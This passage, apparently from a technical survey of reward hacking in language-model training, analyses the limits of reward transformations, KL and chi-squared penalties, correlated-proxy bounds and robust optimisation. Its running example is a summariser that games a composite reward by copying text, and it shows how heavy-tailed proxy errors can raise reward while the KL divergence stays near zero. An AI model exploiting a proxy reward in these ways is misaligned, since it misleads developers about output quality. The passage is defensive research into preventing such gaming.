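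The transformation helps keep an easy component from dominating the reward, because raising that component's score further soon adds little. It limits but does not remove the gain from an artefact that raises several scores at once. If copying raises both scores from the reference to 2 units above it, the reward rises by 1.13, twice the 0.57 gained from a real improvement that raises one score by the same amount. Copying even more soon adds little.

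The log-sigmoid transformation also works poorly with per-component normalisation, which would magnify the small differences left between high scores and restore their influence on the combined reward.

### Staying where the proxy is known to work

All these methods change the reward. Another approach is to limit how far the model moves from the outputs on which people validated the reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from their looser definition of hackability, in which the proxy has a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward under a base policy $\pi_0$. They then prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when the model changes to a policy $\pi$. Let $G$ be the gain in proxy reward and $\Delta$ the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

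$$\Delta\ge\frac1r\Big(G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;D\Big),\qquad D^2=\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved, as the KL divergence does, but it gives more weight to outputs that have become much more probable. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is large relative to this movement, and the gain must be larger when the correlation is weaker.

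Best-of-n selection shows how strict it is. If no two outputs tie, the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. For a normally distributed proxy, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward only above the following correlations:

| Candidates | Proxy gain $G$ | Movement $D$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
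| 32 | 2.07 | 3.91 | 0.85 |

In the earlier example where the harm from copying grows with its square, the composite had a correlation of 0.31 with true value. That is enough for a guarantee with two candidates but not with four. In that example, choosing the best of 16 still beats choosing at random. The bound is more cautious because it must hold for every true reward with the same correlation, including ones for which the composite fails with far fewer candidates.

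The bound partly covers both kinds of collapse, because $r$ falls when the components share an artefact and when poorly chosen weights let one component dominate. But the designer must estimate $r$ by comparing the whole composite with ratings of everything that matters, including properties such as relevance that no component measures.

### When a KL penalty fails

The usual KL penalty gives no comparable guarantee. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that it can fail completely when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

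Suppose a proxy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the starting policy, for any $t$ above 1. A second policy copies the starting policy 99% of the time and otherwise samples from that policy's outputs that score above 10,000. Its average proxy reward is higher by about 150. Those outputs had probability $10^{-12}$ under the starting policy, so the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $0.01\times\ln(10^{12})=0.28$.

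A more extreme policy could pick outputs scoring above one million just 0.1% of the time. The proxy gain is then about 1,500, while the KL divergence is at most 0.04. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero. If the extreme scores come from errors unrelated to quality, the text gets no better. Normally distributed scores don't allow this, because raising the average by $G$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $G^2/2$.

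A chi-squared penalty prevents the trick in this example. Between the two policies, $D$ rises from about 10,000 to about 1,000,000, much faster than the proxy gain. In general, if the proxy's variance is finite, the proxy gain in standard deviations cannot exceed $D$.

Kwa and colleagues also tested existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. The leaflet composite is probably safe from this failure too. A faithfulness check that returns a probability can't exceed 1, and perplexity can't fall below 1, so neither can produce an unlimited reward. A length reward without a cap, like Kim and Seo's, could still fail this way.

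In practice the two penalties may perform similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With each penalty at its best strength, training raised the true reward to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. That difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs with different random seeds.

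### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this approach. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. They solve for that reward exactly, which gives a guaranteed improvement of

$$rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2-G^2}.$$

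When the proxy gain is as large as the movement allows ($G=D$), the second term is zero and the guaranteed improvement is $rG$. With $r=0.32$, that is about twice the earlier bound. Both bounds are positive exactly when $G>\sqrt{1-r^2}\,D$, so the new one guarantees a larger improvement but does not extend the range in which improvement is certain.

The method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in tests that included traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and language model training. The comparison favours it because it optimises for worst-case results. An ensemble of reward models was tested only on the language task, where it improved the true reward just slightly over the starting policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result.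 The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

Distance from the starting policy is also a crude guide to where a reward is reliable. Dai and colleagues instead trained their reward model to predict which words could plausibly come next in its own training data, and penalised responses only for words outside that range. Their reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses within the range, but on only 58.1% of comparisons between responses outside it. Their method raised the gold reward more than KL penalties, ensembles or proxy points did.

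This should help against errors that appear only in unfamiliar text, such as the nearly empty summaries in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but it is unlikely to stop copying. Copied sentences are ordinary prose, which probably appeared often in the faithfulness check's training data, and the starting policy already produces them often. Neither a distance penalty nor a test for unfamiliar words would therefore reduce their reward much.
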